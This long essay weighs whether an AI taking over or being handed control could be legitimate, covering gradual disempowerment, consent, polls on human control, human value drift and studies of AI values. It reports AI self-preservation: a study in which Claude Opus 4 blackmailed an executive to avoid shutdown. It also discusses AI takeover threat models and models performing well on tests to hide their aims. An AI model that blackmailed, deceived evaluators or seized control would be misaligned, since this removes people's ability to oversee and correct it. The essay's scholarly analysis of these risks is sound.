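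The case separates two questions about AI successors that people often confuse. The first is how well things would go if the successor were in charge, which is a question of value. The second is whether it has a right to be in charge, which is a question of legitimacy. Faggella's criteria for a "worthy successor" concern value. An AI could meet all of them and have no more right to seize the world than Elmer had to the farm. One of Barnett's critics warned that if we looked only at value, we would have to excuse genocide whenever the killers' descendants were happier or more numerous than the victims' would have been. Barnett replied that he doesn't regard human extinction as anything close to fine.

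People sometimes lose control of their affairs because someone else would manage them better. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares rule by a superior AI to a conservatorship, in which a judge finds that a person can't look after their own interests and appoints someone to decide for them. The singer Britney Spears was under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule, and had a say in whether she could marry or have children. An AI might put all of humanity under a conservatorship for our own good, and it might be right that it would decide better than we do.

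But a court won't put someone in charge of another person's money just because they would handle it better. The person must be unable to manage, a third party must decide whether that is true, and the court can end the arrangement, as it did for Spears. If an AI took charge of humanity, there would be no court above them both to hear the case or end the arrangement.

A government's legitimacy depends partly on its results. One that kept winning elections but let its people starve would have little claim to rule. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), legitimacy also depends on informed consent, equal control among citizens, and their ability to challenge decisions. An AI whose reasoning nobody could follow would have trouble meeting all of these conditions, however well it governed, partly because people can't give informed consent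 to something they don't understand.

A strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, will say that legitimacy matters only because seizures of power tend to end badly. Even on that view, it would be unwise to let a successor take over whenever it judged itself the better ruler. The paperclip machine could easily reach that judgment, since by its standards nobody else would make enough paperclips. A successor's willingness to use force is also evidence about its character. Another of Barnett's critics said that some successors would be worthier than others, and that an AI that took control violently would probably be among the less worthy.

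Perhaps people could leave the world to AIs, as the owner of a farm can leave it to anyone she likes, within the law. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that they can't do so directly at present, because the law generally treats AI systems as tools or products, which can't own property or pass it on. It compares them to pets. The American hotel owner Leona Helmsley tried to leave twelve million dollars to her dog, Trouble, and a judge cut the amount to two million. If the law changed, a lonely man could leave his savings to his AI companion, and it would be hard to say that he had wronged anyone. But the same work raises the question of whether a thousand such companions could move markets or influence elections by pooling their inheritances. No one would have agreed to that result, even though each gift was voluntary.

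### Losing influence without violence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control in roughly this way without any AI rebelling or planning it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can work without people. The second reason may be more important, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

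You can buy a cup of coffee because people will grow, ship and brew it for money, which you probably earned by working. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most of that money would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Managers who insisted on keeping people in charge would lose business to competitors who put AI in charge.

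Governments could also come to need people less. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar. It might also have AI police and armed drones that never refuse an order, whereas soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds that included their neighbours.

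Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If wages collapse and the state gives everyone a generous income from AI profits, people can still buy coffee. But they will depend on the state for everything, and they will have lost their economic leverage over it because it no longer needs much from them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what happens. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People might then die out even though no one decided to kill them.

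It is uncertain how likely any of this is. The oil states offer some evidence, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a government's sudden independence from its taxpayers. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. If mass unemployment brought down governments halfway through, people might stop the process, or things might go wrong faster and more violently.

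The loss would also have to be permanent to compare with a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how step-by-step delegation to AI can wear away the institutions through which people might change their minds. The damage becomes existential only when people have permanently lost any practical means of revising the arrangements, even if they still have the formal authority to do so. Depending on machines or temporarily losing control would not be enough.

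Gradual disempowerment counts as an AI takeover, as the term is used here, if AI systems gain decisive control without humanity's agreement. But it might instead leave nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that could plausibly be met and to reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it, just as a crew can lose control of a ship in a storm.

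Of all the ways AI could replace us, this one would look most like a change of generation. Nobody would have to die early, people could go on having children, and humans and AIs would live side by side for decades. Chin and colleagues mention three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. AIs might dominate people, leave them unable to get what they want, or come to mainly determine humanity's future. A well-fed population that still enjoyed its daily life might suffer only the last kind, which Bales calls disenfranchisement.

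Barnett's comparison fits this case less well than it might seem. Every generation eventually loses its say, but people who grow old have usually had a turn at running things, and they give way to people who are about to have theirs. A girl who is four when humanity loses its influence will never have a turn, and neither will her children. She might have a pleasant life and never complain, but she would be like an adult whose parents make all her decisions and never die.

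### Who could agree for humanity

A handover would avoid these objections, because the people affected would have agreed to it. But it is hard to say whose agreement would be enough. If it had to be unanimous, a single person could block it. If a few governments or companies could agree on everyone's behalf, most of the people affected would have no say, and the result would be a takeover that some humans had helped to arrange.

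A bare majority vote seems much too little to justify handing control to AI for good. Most people who lose an election accept being bound by laws they opposed, partly because they can try again in a few years. A permanent handover would take away that chance. The harder a decision is to reverse, the more agreement it should need, just as many countries require more than a bare majority to change their constitution.

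Even a unanimous vote would leave out children and everyone not yet born. Parents make decisions for their children as trustees, so they can choose a school but can't sell a child into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can't even sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later freedom. If he was right, perhaps no generation has the authority to agree to a permanent handover. Having each generation approve only the next small step wouldn't help, since a series of approved steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

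A defender of handover can reply that every generation makes irreversible choices for later ones. Our ancestors drove the mammoth towards extinction and founded the countries we live in without asking us. A rule against all such choices would forbid almost everything. But people who inherit a country with bad borders can still govern it, argue about it and sometimes redraw the borders. A permanent handover would take away later generations' means of responding to every other mistake.

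Perhaps people could agree to a handover they could cancel. They might let an AI system run the economy for ten years and then vote on whether to keep it. This would be much easier to justify, and it would be closer to hiring a manager than to choosing a successor, because people who can take control back whenever they like haven't given it up. For the trial to be genuine, they would have to be able to judge the system's work without its help, and still know how to run an economy after ten years of not doing it.

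Most people in the United States want humans to stay in control. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with Democrats and Republicans only five points apart. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled.

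Many people seem to fear gradual loss of control more than sudden death. In an October 2026 poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

Public support for stopping AI altogether depends on how pollsters ask the question. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of US voters supported a bill to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence. But when the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. In the same poll, 57% would have banned a local data center if the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38%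 would have banned it if the alternative came with safeguards.

These polls don't show that people would refuse every handover. None of the questions asked whether a wise, kind and conscious AI should eventually take charge. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. The results do count against the claim that humanity's use of chatbots, or its failure to stop the companies, means it has already accepted its replacement, since people who ask for an off switch have not agreed to give up the power to turn the machine off.

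Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a statement in which campaigners call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would still need the public's support. The statement doesn't say how much support would be enough, or whether it must come from one country's public or the world's.

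On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a similar position on control in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather not build superintelligence at all if it meant giving up human control of the future. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They warned that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond our understanding. Altman, who had once boasted that nobody could out-accelerate him, added that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

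Besides ruling out an AI seizing power, the commitment would rule out the benevolent ruler expected by the lab employee Teslo quotes, and it is hard to reconcile with any permanent handover, even a popular one. But OpenAI, which made the promise, makes money from building these systems and has an interest in keeping the public's trust. In its favour, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

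Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society should make that decision. Meanwhile, a few companies keep making decisions that affect everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". People may disagree with him about the size of the risk, but anyone who risks other people's lives needs their permission even when the risk is small, and no company has asked for it.

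## How far human values change, and how far AI values differ

People who object to an AI takeover usually assume that the future would otherwise belong to people with roughly their own values. Premise 1 contradicts this assumption. Natural selection won't produce a new human species in the next few centuries, so over that period the premise has to be about values.

Hanson argues that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. He assumes that human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail, that they have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that even if AI never takes over, our descendants will be "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems whose goals differ from their makers' goals.

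By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years in the age of farming and now doubles about every twenty, a fiftyfold rise in the growth rate. Another rise of that size would cut the doubling time to about five months. If cultural change sped up as much, a thirty-year-old would see as much of it by the age of fifty as a thousand years would bring at today's rate.

It is hard to see how human workers could double the economy every five months. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself imagines uploaded minds producing this kind of growth. So the third assumption probably requires machine minds of some sort, which weakens the claim that our descendants would change this fast anyway. The first two assumptions are about the past, and we have evidence to test them.

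### Forty years of surveys

Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people around the world many of the same questions. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses an analysis of 40 of these questions in the 76 countries that took part more than once, with 406,185 respondents up to 2022. The researchers measured how far apart countries' average answers were. Overall, countries' values moved apart, although some social scientists had expected trade and rising incomes to bring them together. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on how important it is for children to learn obedience.

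Some of these changes are large for such a short time. Between interviewers' first and most recent visits, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32% to 49%.

This supports Hanson's first assumption more clearly than his second. Attitudes to personal freedom changed a lot in rich Western countries but stayed about the same across Asia and Africa as a whole, although many Asian countries grew rich in those years. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. However, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada. Growth may affect how fast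 values change, as Hanson supposes, without determining which values change or in what direction.

Hanson calls the results mildly good news because the rest of the world isn't following the West. But he adds that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually.

We can't predict much about the next four hundred years from forty years of data. The countries' values moved apart more slowly in later surveys, so extending the early trend would already have overestimated the divergence. The spread between countries also doesn't measure how far each has moved from its own past, since it would stay the same if they all moved together. And researchers tend to ask questions they expect people to answer differently. They don't ask parents in 76 countries whether they want their children to be healthy, so the survey probably makes human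 values look less stable than they are.

### Changing minds or changing people

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, which tracks American opinion, dropped the question. Either people had changed their minds, or people with the old view had died and younger people with a different view had taken their place.

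Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested which kind of change is more common. They used 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from interviews in which the General Social Survey questioned the same people three times over four years, all between 2006 and 2014. If people really change their minds, their new answers should last, so the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they only waver around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer with the formula

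E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The important number is φ, the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It is 0.5 if everyone has a settled view and rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If all of them had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

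Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in 75 of the 183 measures. For most of the others, less than 1% of people changed, and the figure was never above 5%. Gay rights stood out because all six questions about them showed some lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their own positions. National views on legalizing marijuana also shifted, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

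Small changes can add up over a lifetime. If a random 1% of people changed their minds about something every two years, about 22% would have done so at least once in fifty years of adult life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the conclusion that adults rarely change is based on short studies, and that longer studies provide growing evidence that people do change after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey's method would also miss a shift that moved everyone's answers by the same amount, because the constant α would absorb it.

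If they are broadly right, part of Hanson's case becomes stronger, because a country's values can change almost completely without many people being persuaded of anything, and such change can easily be value drift. But it isn't always drift, since young people who reject a ban on interracial marriage may have excellent reasons.

But the same finding makes a fiftyfold acceleration hard to believe for biological humans. If values change mostly when one generation replaces another, they can't change much faster than people grow up and die. Children would still take about twenty years to reach adulthood even if the economy doubled every five months, and medicine that kept old people alive longer would slow the turnover further. Hanson could answer that adults did change their minds about gay rights, and that they would face more such questions if growth were faster. That might speed up value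 change somewhat, though most people kept their views over the four years even on gay rights.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

Hanson says people tell him they worry more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans because the humans would still share far more of our values. He complains that they can't say much about why. Part of an answer comes from anthropology.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They tested this on 3,460 paragraphs from written accounts of 60 societies in six regions of the world. They found 962 moral judgements of these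 behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where someone who stole openly could win admiration for showing that he wasn't afraid. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The result is weaker than it looks from the figure of 961 out of 962. The accounts showed approval of respecting property in 54 of the societies but approval of fair division in only 9, and an account that doesn't mention a rule is no evidence that people accepted it. Curry and colleagues could record whether people approved of a behaviour, but not how strongly they approved or what they did when two rules conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with some putting family before the group and others doing the reverse.

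The psychologist Paul Bloom, whose comment appeared with the article, wasn't sure what would count as refuting the theory. He has utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and some anarchist communities would reject deference to superiors. He also thinks morality covers much more than cooperation, including how people treat the dead.

A bigger problem for predicting the future is that very different societies can share the seven rules. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed over who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. A slave trader and an abolitionist could both have accepted all seven rules. So we have some reason to expect that people five hundred years from now will admire courage and loyalty, but we can't infer from this evidence whom they will be loyal to or how they will treat everyone else.

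Everyone in these accounts also had a human body and depended on other people to stay alive. If Curry and colleagues are right about where the rules come from, they should last as long as people need each other's cooperation, and might weaken among people who got everything they needed from machines.

Their theory might also apply to AIs. AIs that trade and share work with one another would face some of the same problems people do, and might come to keep promises and respect property. But a rule about helping your group doesn't specify who belongs to it. AIs that no longer needed humans could follow all seven rules among themselves and still treat us as we treat chickens.

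### An argument that may prove too much

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Hanson (2025) summarized their argument the same day in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. In his summary, they argue that you can't tell much about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training shaped it. Someone who had watched our early ancestors evolve, for instance, could hardly have foreseen a taste for ice cream or for sex with contraception. Similarly, we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that joyful minds are rare among possible minds, so the AIs probably won't enjoy the world they take.

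Hanson objects that the same reasoning applies to our human descendants, because selection and training of some kind will shape them too. If we can't predict what they will want, and they will be much more powerful than we are, then we should also expect them to kill anyone weaker and to feel no joy. Few people who fear AI expect this of their great-grandchildren.

One reader replied that selection starting from humans will probably produce modified humans, not something alien. Another, whom Hanson addressed as one of the book's authors, compared minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to a working engine's blueprint will make it fail, but engineers who know what they are doing can improve it. On this view, good things last when beings who care about them deliberately make others who also care. Hanson answered that the book doesn't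 discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they would be easier to make in human descendants than in AIs.

At present, human children are probably more likely than AIs to share our values, because parents don't have to understand how a baby's brain comes to respond to faces, pain and affection. It does so without their help. Culture can make adults' values very different from their ancestors', but a baby born today has much the same kind of brain as one born ten thousand years ago. The developers of a language model usually start with a network of random numbers, so anything like affection has to come from the training.

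Hanson doesn't think the difference is so great, because he thinks culture makes humans quite pliable too. The Shakers, an American religious sect, support his view. In the nineteenth century they persuaded several thousand people to give up sex for life. But because they had no children, they could replace their members only through conversion and adoption, and today only a handful are left. Biology limited how long the value could flourish, even though it didn't stop people from adopting it. Genetic engineering might eventually loosen such limits, so the argument from shared biology is much stronger for the next two centuries than for the next two thousand years.

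Hanson also doubts that the values of a trained mind are as unpredictable as the argument requires. When Vasco Grilo reposted the essay on a discussion forum in January 2026, Falk Lieder, who studies human decision-making, argued that people could have predicted the taste for ice cream. An animal that needs sugar will evolve a simple way of detecting it, which will also respond to similar things, including things that didn't exist when it evolved. If researchers can predict such mistakes in AI, they may be able to prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, which hardly anyone could have predicted from natural selection.

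Another reader thought Hanson had overstated the premise, because the book's argument requires only that nobody can reliably predict the details of an AI's values. Hanson replied that if we could predict the broad features of those values, we could make AIs with broad features we liked.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of sucralose, an artificial sweetener, which shows why this might not be enough. A taste for sweet things used to lead people to food that gave them energy. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to make people happy might end up with an aim that sounds right in outline, but achieve it in a way that gives people nothing they need.

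Two other considerations favour Hanson. Grilo quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders mostly choose friendly dogs to reproduce, and AI companies likewise decide which systems to release and try to get rid of dangerous behaviour. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, according to a summary of his essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, thinks AIs will occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn mostly from human writing.

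Both are reasons to expect AIs to be less alien than a mind picked at random. But breeders can select only for behaviour they can see, and a dog can't work out that it should act friendly until the breeder has gone. Boudry's comparison also stops applying after a takeover, when humans would no longer decide which systems to keep.

So Hanson's objection succeeds against anyone who relies on unpredictability alone, but adding that our descendants will begin life with human brains answers it, at least while that remains true.

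### Clock time and event time

Some people told Hanson that AI differs from other descendants because it might change faster. He replied that human values will change fairly fast too, and that he isn't sure why he should care about clock time instead of the rate of events the creatures involved experience. *AI is Acceleration* applies the same idea to consciousness. Hanson thinks that people have always run some risk of losing it as they changed their bodies and surroundings, and that AIs may go through more such changes in less time.

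Suppose a civilization of software minds thinks a hundred times as fast as we do. In ten calendar years, its members would live through a thousand years of arguments, discoveries and second thoughts. If their values changed in that time about as much as European values have changed since the year 1000, it would be odd to call them reckless, because the change would have happened at an ordinary speed in their own experience of time. Hanson is right that nothing about a calendar year makes it the proper unit for measuring moral change.

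But the answer depends on whose events we count, because human brains would not speed up along with the software. A woman who was forty at the start would be fifty at the end, with ten years' experience to help her make sense of a thousand years of change. If her country held an election every four years, the AIs would go through four centuries of change between elections. People notice, debate and correct mistakes at human speed, so faster change gives them fewer chances to do so.

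A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* accepts much of Hanson's view, including that value drift isn't specific to AI and could affect free AIs as well as humans. But the commenter thinks AI makes the problem urgent because everything would change much faster. Faster change also means we might still be alive when descendants with frightening values arrive. They could hurt us if they arrived in 2040, but not if they arrived in the year 4000.

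### Measuring the values of AI models

Arguments about training concern what AIs might come to value. Researchers have also tried to measure what particular models already value, and some have asked people the same questions. The studies below are from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the methods will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models were more inclined than the people to favour doing nothing.

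In a second experiment, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models leaned towards "no" with both wordings, so their advice reversed when only the wording changed. The people showed no such lean. Comparisons between models at different stages of training suggested that the biases came from the later stage, in which developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. The models' answers to these dilemmas were recognizably human and sometimes kinder than ours, but they partly reflected a bias towards "no" rather than a moral view.

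In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The larger models chose more consistently, as if they had a stable set of preferences. Few people would defend some of these preferences. For example, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

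That number is easy to overinterpret. A model that must choose between two groups of people can't answer that their lives are worth the same, so a slight lean can look like a firm ranking. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how reliable such measurements are when researchers use them to say which human culture a model resembles. Small changes in how they presented the questions could change the result, and a model that resembled a culture on some topics did not reliably resemble it on others.

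Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in people's answers didn't last, so people are inconsistent too. But they usually return to a view of their own. If a model's answer depends mostly on the format of the question, it may have no settled view to return to, so it would make little sense to ask how far its values are from ours.

What a model does can also differ from what it says. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of an email account at an imaginary company. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they had no human comparison group. Some people would no doubt blackmail someone to save their own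 lives. Still, the same models could explain why blackmail is wrong, so asking them about it would have given a misleading picture of what they would do.

All of these tests involved models that people could retrain or switch off. Asking such models questions and watching how they behave does reveal something about how they would use power. But a model that might seize power has the most reason to do well on these tests while people still have that control.

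## What follows if values will change anyway

Suppose Hanson is right about the pace of change, and people a few centuries from now will care about almost nothing we care about. The evidence doesn't show that values change this fast, but assuming they do lets us see what would follow. Supporters of the indifference conclusion see a reason not to worry about an AI takeover, because it seems to cause no further loss if humanity will lose its present values anyway.

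### A reason to steer more

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest reply in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is only a bias towards our own group.

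Hanson argues that the beliefs are false because AIs will be more like us than people fear and future humans will be less like us than people hope. Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more support. In his view, Hanson concludes too quickly that AIs that fit into a human economy will have human-like values, and takes for granted that laws will still protect people when AIs hold most of the hard power.

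Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting, and he grants all of it for the sake of argument. Suppose that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants seemed to us like the paperclip machine and built a world that contained nothing we could value. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cares about the future should then want more control over where values go. The drift would be a second danger, and it would not make an AI takeover any safer.

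According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson doesn't expect AI to destroy much more value than other future scenarios would. That could be true because AI would destroy little, or because the other scenarios would destroy a great deal. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, but the argument from drift supports the second.

Carlsmith's advice is useful only if people can affect how values change. If they can't, and the future would be equally worthless with or without a takeover, then perhaps we should be indifferent about the very long run. But Carlsmith distinguishes making the future good from stopping AIs from killing everyone, and value drift has no bearing on the second problem.

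People can steer future values without fixing today's opinions for ever, by leaving room for moral progress that they would accept on reflection. They can also do it without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. You divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The case is less clear when developers train an existing AI system to want something different.

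### What the ancient Greeks would think

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't try to replace us with people more like themselves. It seems to follow that we should leave our descendants alone.

Carlsmith thinks the people produced by a change in values are the wrong people to ask whether it was good. Almost anyone is glad that whatever produced them didn't aim for somebody with different values. If we carelessly created a civilization devoted to causing as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered, but that would not be evidence that we had acted well.

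Carlsmith would instead ask the Greeks whether, once they had understood our values and thought them over, they would be glad not to have shaped us more in their own image. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature. On an optimistic view of moral progress, we could explain to him why nobody is by nature another person's property, and he would come to agree. Preventing later people from abolishing slavery would then have been a mistake by his own standards.

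Hanson can't easily use this optimistic answer, because he denies that reasoning has done much to change values. If the Greeks would approve of us after reflection, their example gives us no reason to accept changes that we would reject after reflection. If they would still be horrified, they had good reason, by their own standards, to try to prevent us. Carlsmith questions why it would be good to copy their inaction, since doing so would likely lead to a future that horrifies us even when we fully understand it.

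In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's arguments with three critics about how people from the past would judge our world. Hanson says a visitor from the ancient world might be upset that people no longer worship the old gods, respect their family line or defer to their elders, and that they are more self-indulgent and promiscuous. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock, see a lot of good in our world and probably change their mind about slavery. He thinks people worshipped Apollo largely for practical reasons, and would be happy to stop once those reasons were gone.

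The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions a novel in which Plato visits the present and instantly accepts modern views about women and race. Aaronson finds the speed implausible, but thinks our world might seem ordinary to Plato after ten years.

Plato could get used to our values without endorsing them, as people get used to prison. If he spent ten years in our schools, offices and shops, he might pick up our values for the same reasons everyone else here has them, which would only confirm what Hanson says about how values change. The test works only if Plato changes his mind because of what he learns about women or slavery, not because he wants his new neighbours to like him. Carlsmith accepts that there may be no purely factual answer to which kinds of change count as rational.

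### Drift that people would endorse

The same change can be both value drift and endorsed change, because the first term refers to how the change came about and the second to what the earlier people would think of it. Suppose that washing machines and a shortage of office workers did more than any argument to persuade families that their daughters should have careers. A great-grandmother who believed that women belonged at home might still approve of the change once she understood her great-granddaughters' lives.

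Hanson's case is mostly about what causes values to change. He thinks competition, wealth and technology have changed them and that arguments have done little. Even if he is right, earlier people might have welcomed many of the results. The argument for indifference to a takeover works only if values drift in ways we would not endorse, because only such drift makes the default future a loss by our standards. If we would endorse most of the changes of the next thousand years, our descendants' values will be better than ours by our own standards, and a takeover could prevent that improvement. So people who believe in moral progress have more reason to fear a takeover.

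Competition may also have shaped our ideas about how to reflect. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest or because people adopted them to avoid conquest or keep up with richer countries. Without such pressure, the commenter says, societies can quickly backslide or drift at random, and we don't know how to prevent it. If this is right, a society that shut out competition in order to think in peace might gradually get worse at thinking, and so at judging which of its own changes were improvements.

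### What there is to preserve

In a conversation with Hanson, again in Lantz's paraphrase, the AI researcher Katja Grace says it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks is good. She suggests that people's practical goals have changed a lot, while a core of deeper values, such as experiencing happiness, has changed much less. Hanson answers that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us.

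Hanson adds that people don't know which of their goals are the deep ones. A businessman may not know whether he wants profits so that people will like him, or wants people to like him because it is good for profits. Hanson says that if we are this confused about ourselves, we are badly placed to complain that an AI does the right things for the wrong reasons.

Grace replies that she can't say exactly what she cares about, but she is fairly sure it would be missing from a world where nothing ever happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger.

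Hanson then describes values that range from specific to general. You might not mind a song disappearing as long as people still like hip hop, or hip hop disappearing as long as there is music, or even music disappearing as long as people enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. It bothers him that no principle tells us where to stop. Grace says the principle is that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

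Hanson's ladder is a good argument against insisting that our descendants keep hip hop. But someone who can't say which rung she cares about can still be certain that she doesn't want to lose everything on it. Being unsure what matters is also a reason to avoid losses that we can't reverse.

### Whether the difference would fade

Drift could also make a takeover unimportant if it led human and AI civilizations to much the same values, since it would then matter less which of them ran the world first. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on this convergence.

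Give each future a score between 0, worthless by our lights, and 1, as good as it could be. One year at a score of 1 is one value-year. Each future starts at a score *S* and moves towards a limit *L*, quickly at first and then more slowly, so that after *t* years its score is

*V*(*t*) = *L* + (*S* − *L*)e^(−*t*/500)

With a decay time of 500 years, about 37% of the original distance from the limit remains after 500 years, and about 1% remains after 2,300 years.

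Suppose that a future under human control starts at 0.9 and a future after an AI takeover starts at 0.1. If they have the same limit, the gap between them starts at 0.8 and shrinks towards nothing. Adding up the gap over all time gives

0.8 × 500 = 400 value-years

If the futures approach the same limit of 0.5, each would contain about 500,000 value-years over a million years, so a difference of 400 would be less than 0.1 per cent of that.

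If the human future instead settles at 0.55 and the AI future at 0.45, the gap never closes. Over a million years it adds up to about 100,000 value-years, roughly 250 times the previous total. The table gives the totals for these two cases and two others.

| What happens over a million years | Human future | AI future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move to 0.5 | 500,200 | 499,800 | 400 |
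| Both move to 0 | 450 | 50 | 400 |
| Human future moves to 0.55, AI future to 0.45 | 550,175 | 449,825 | 100,350 |
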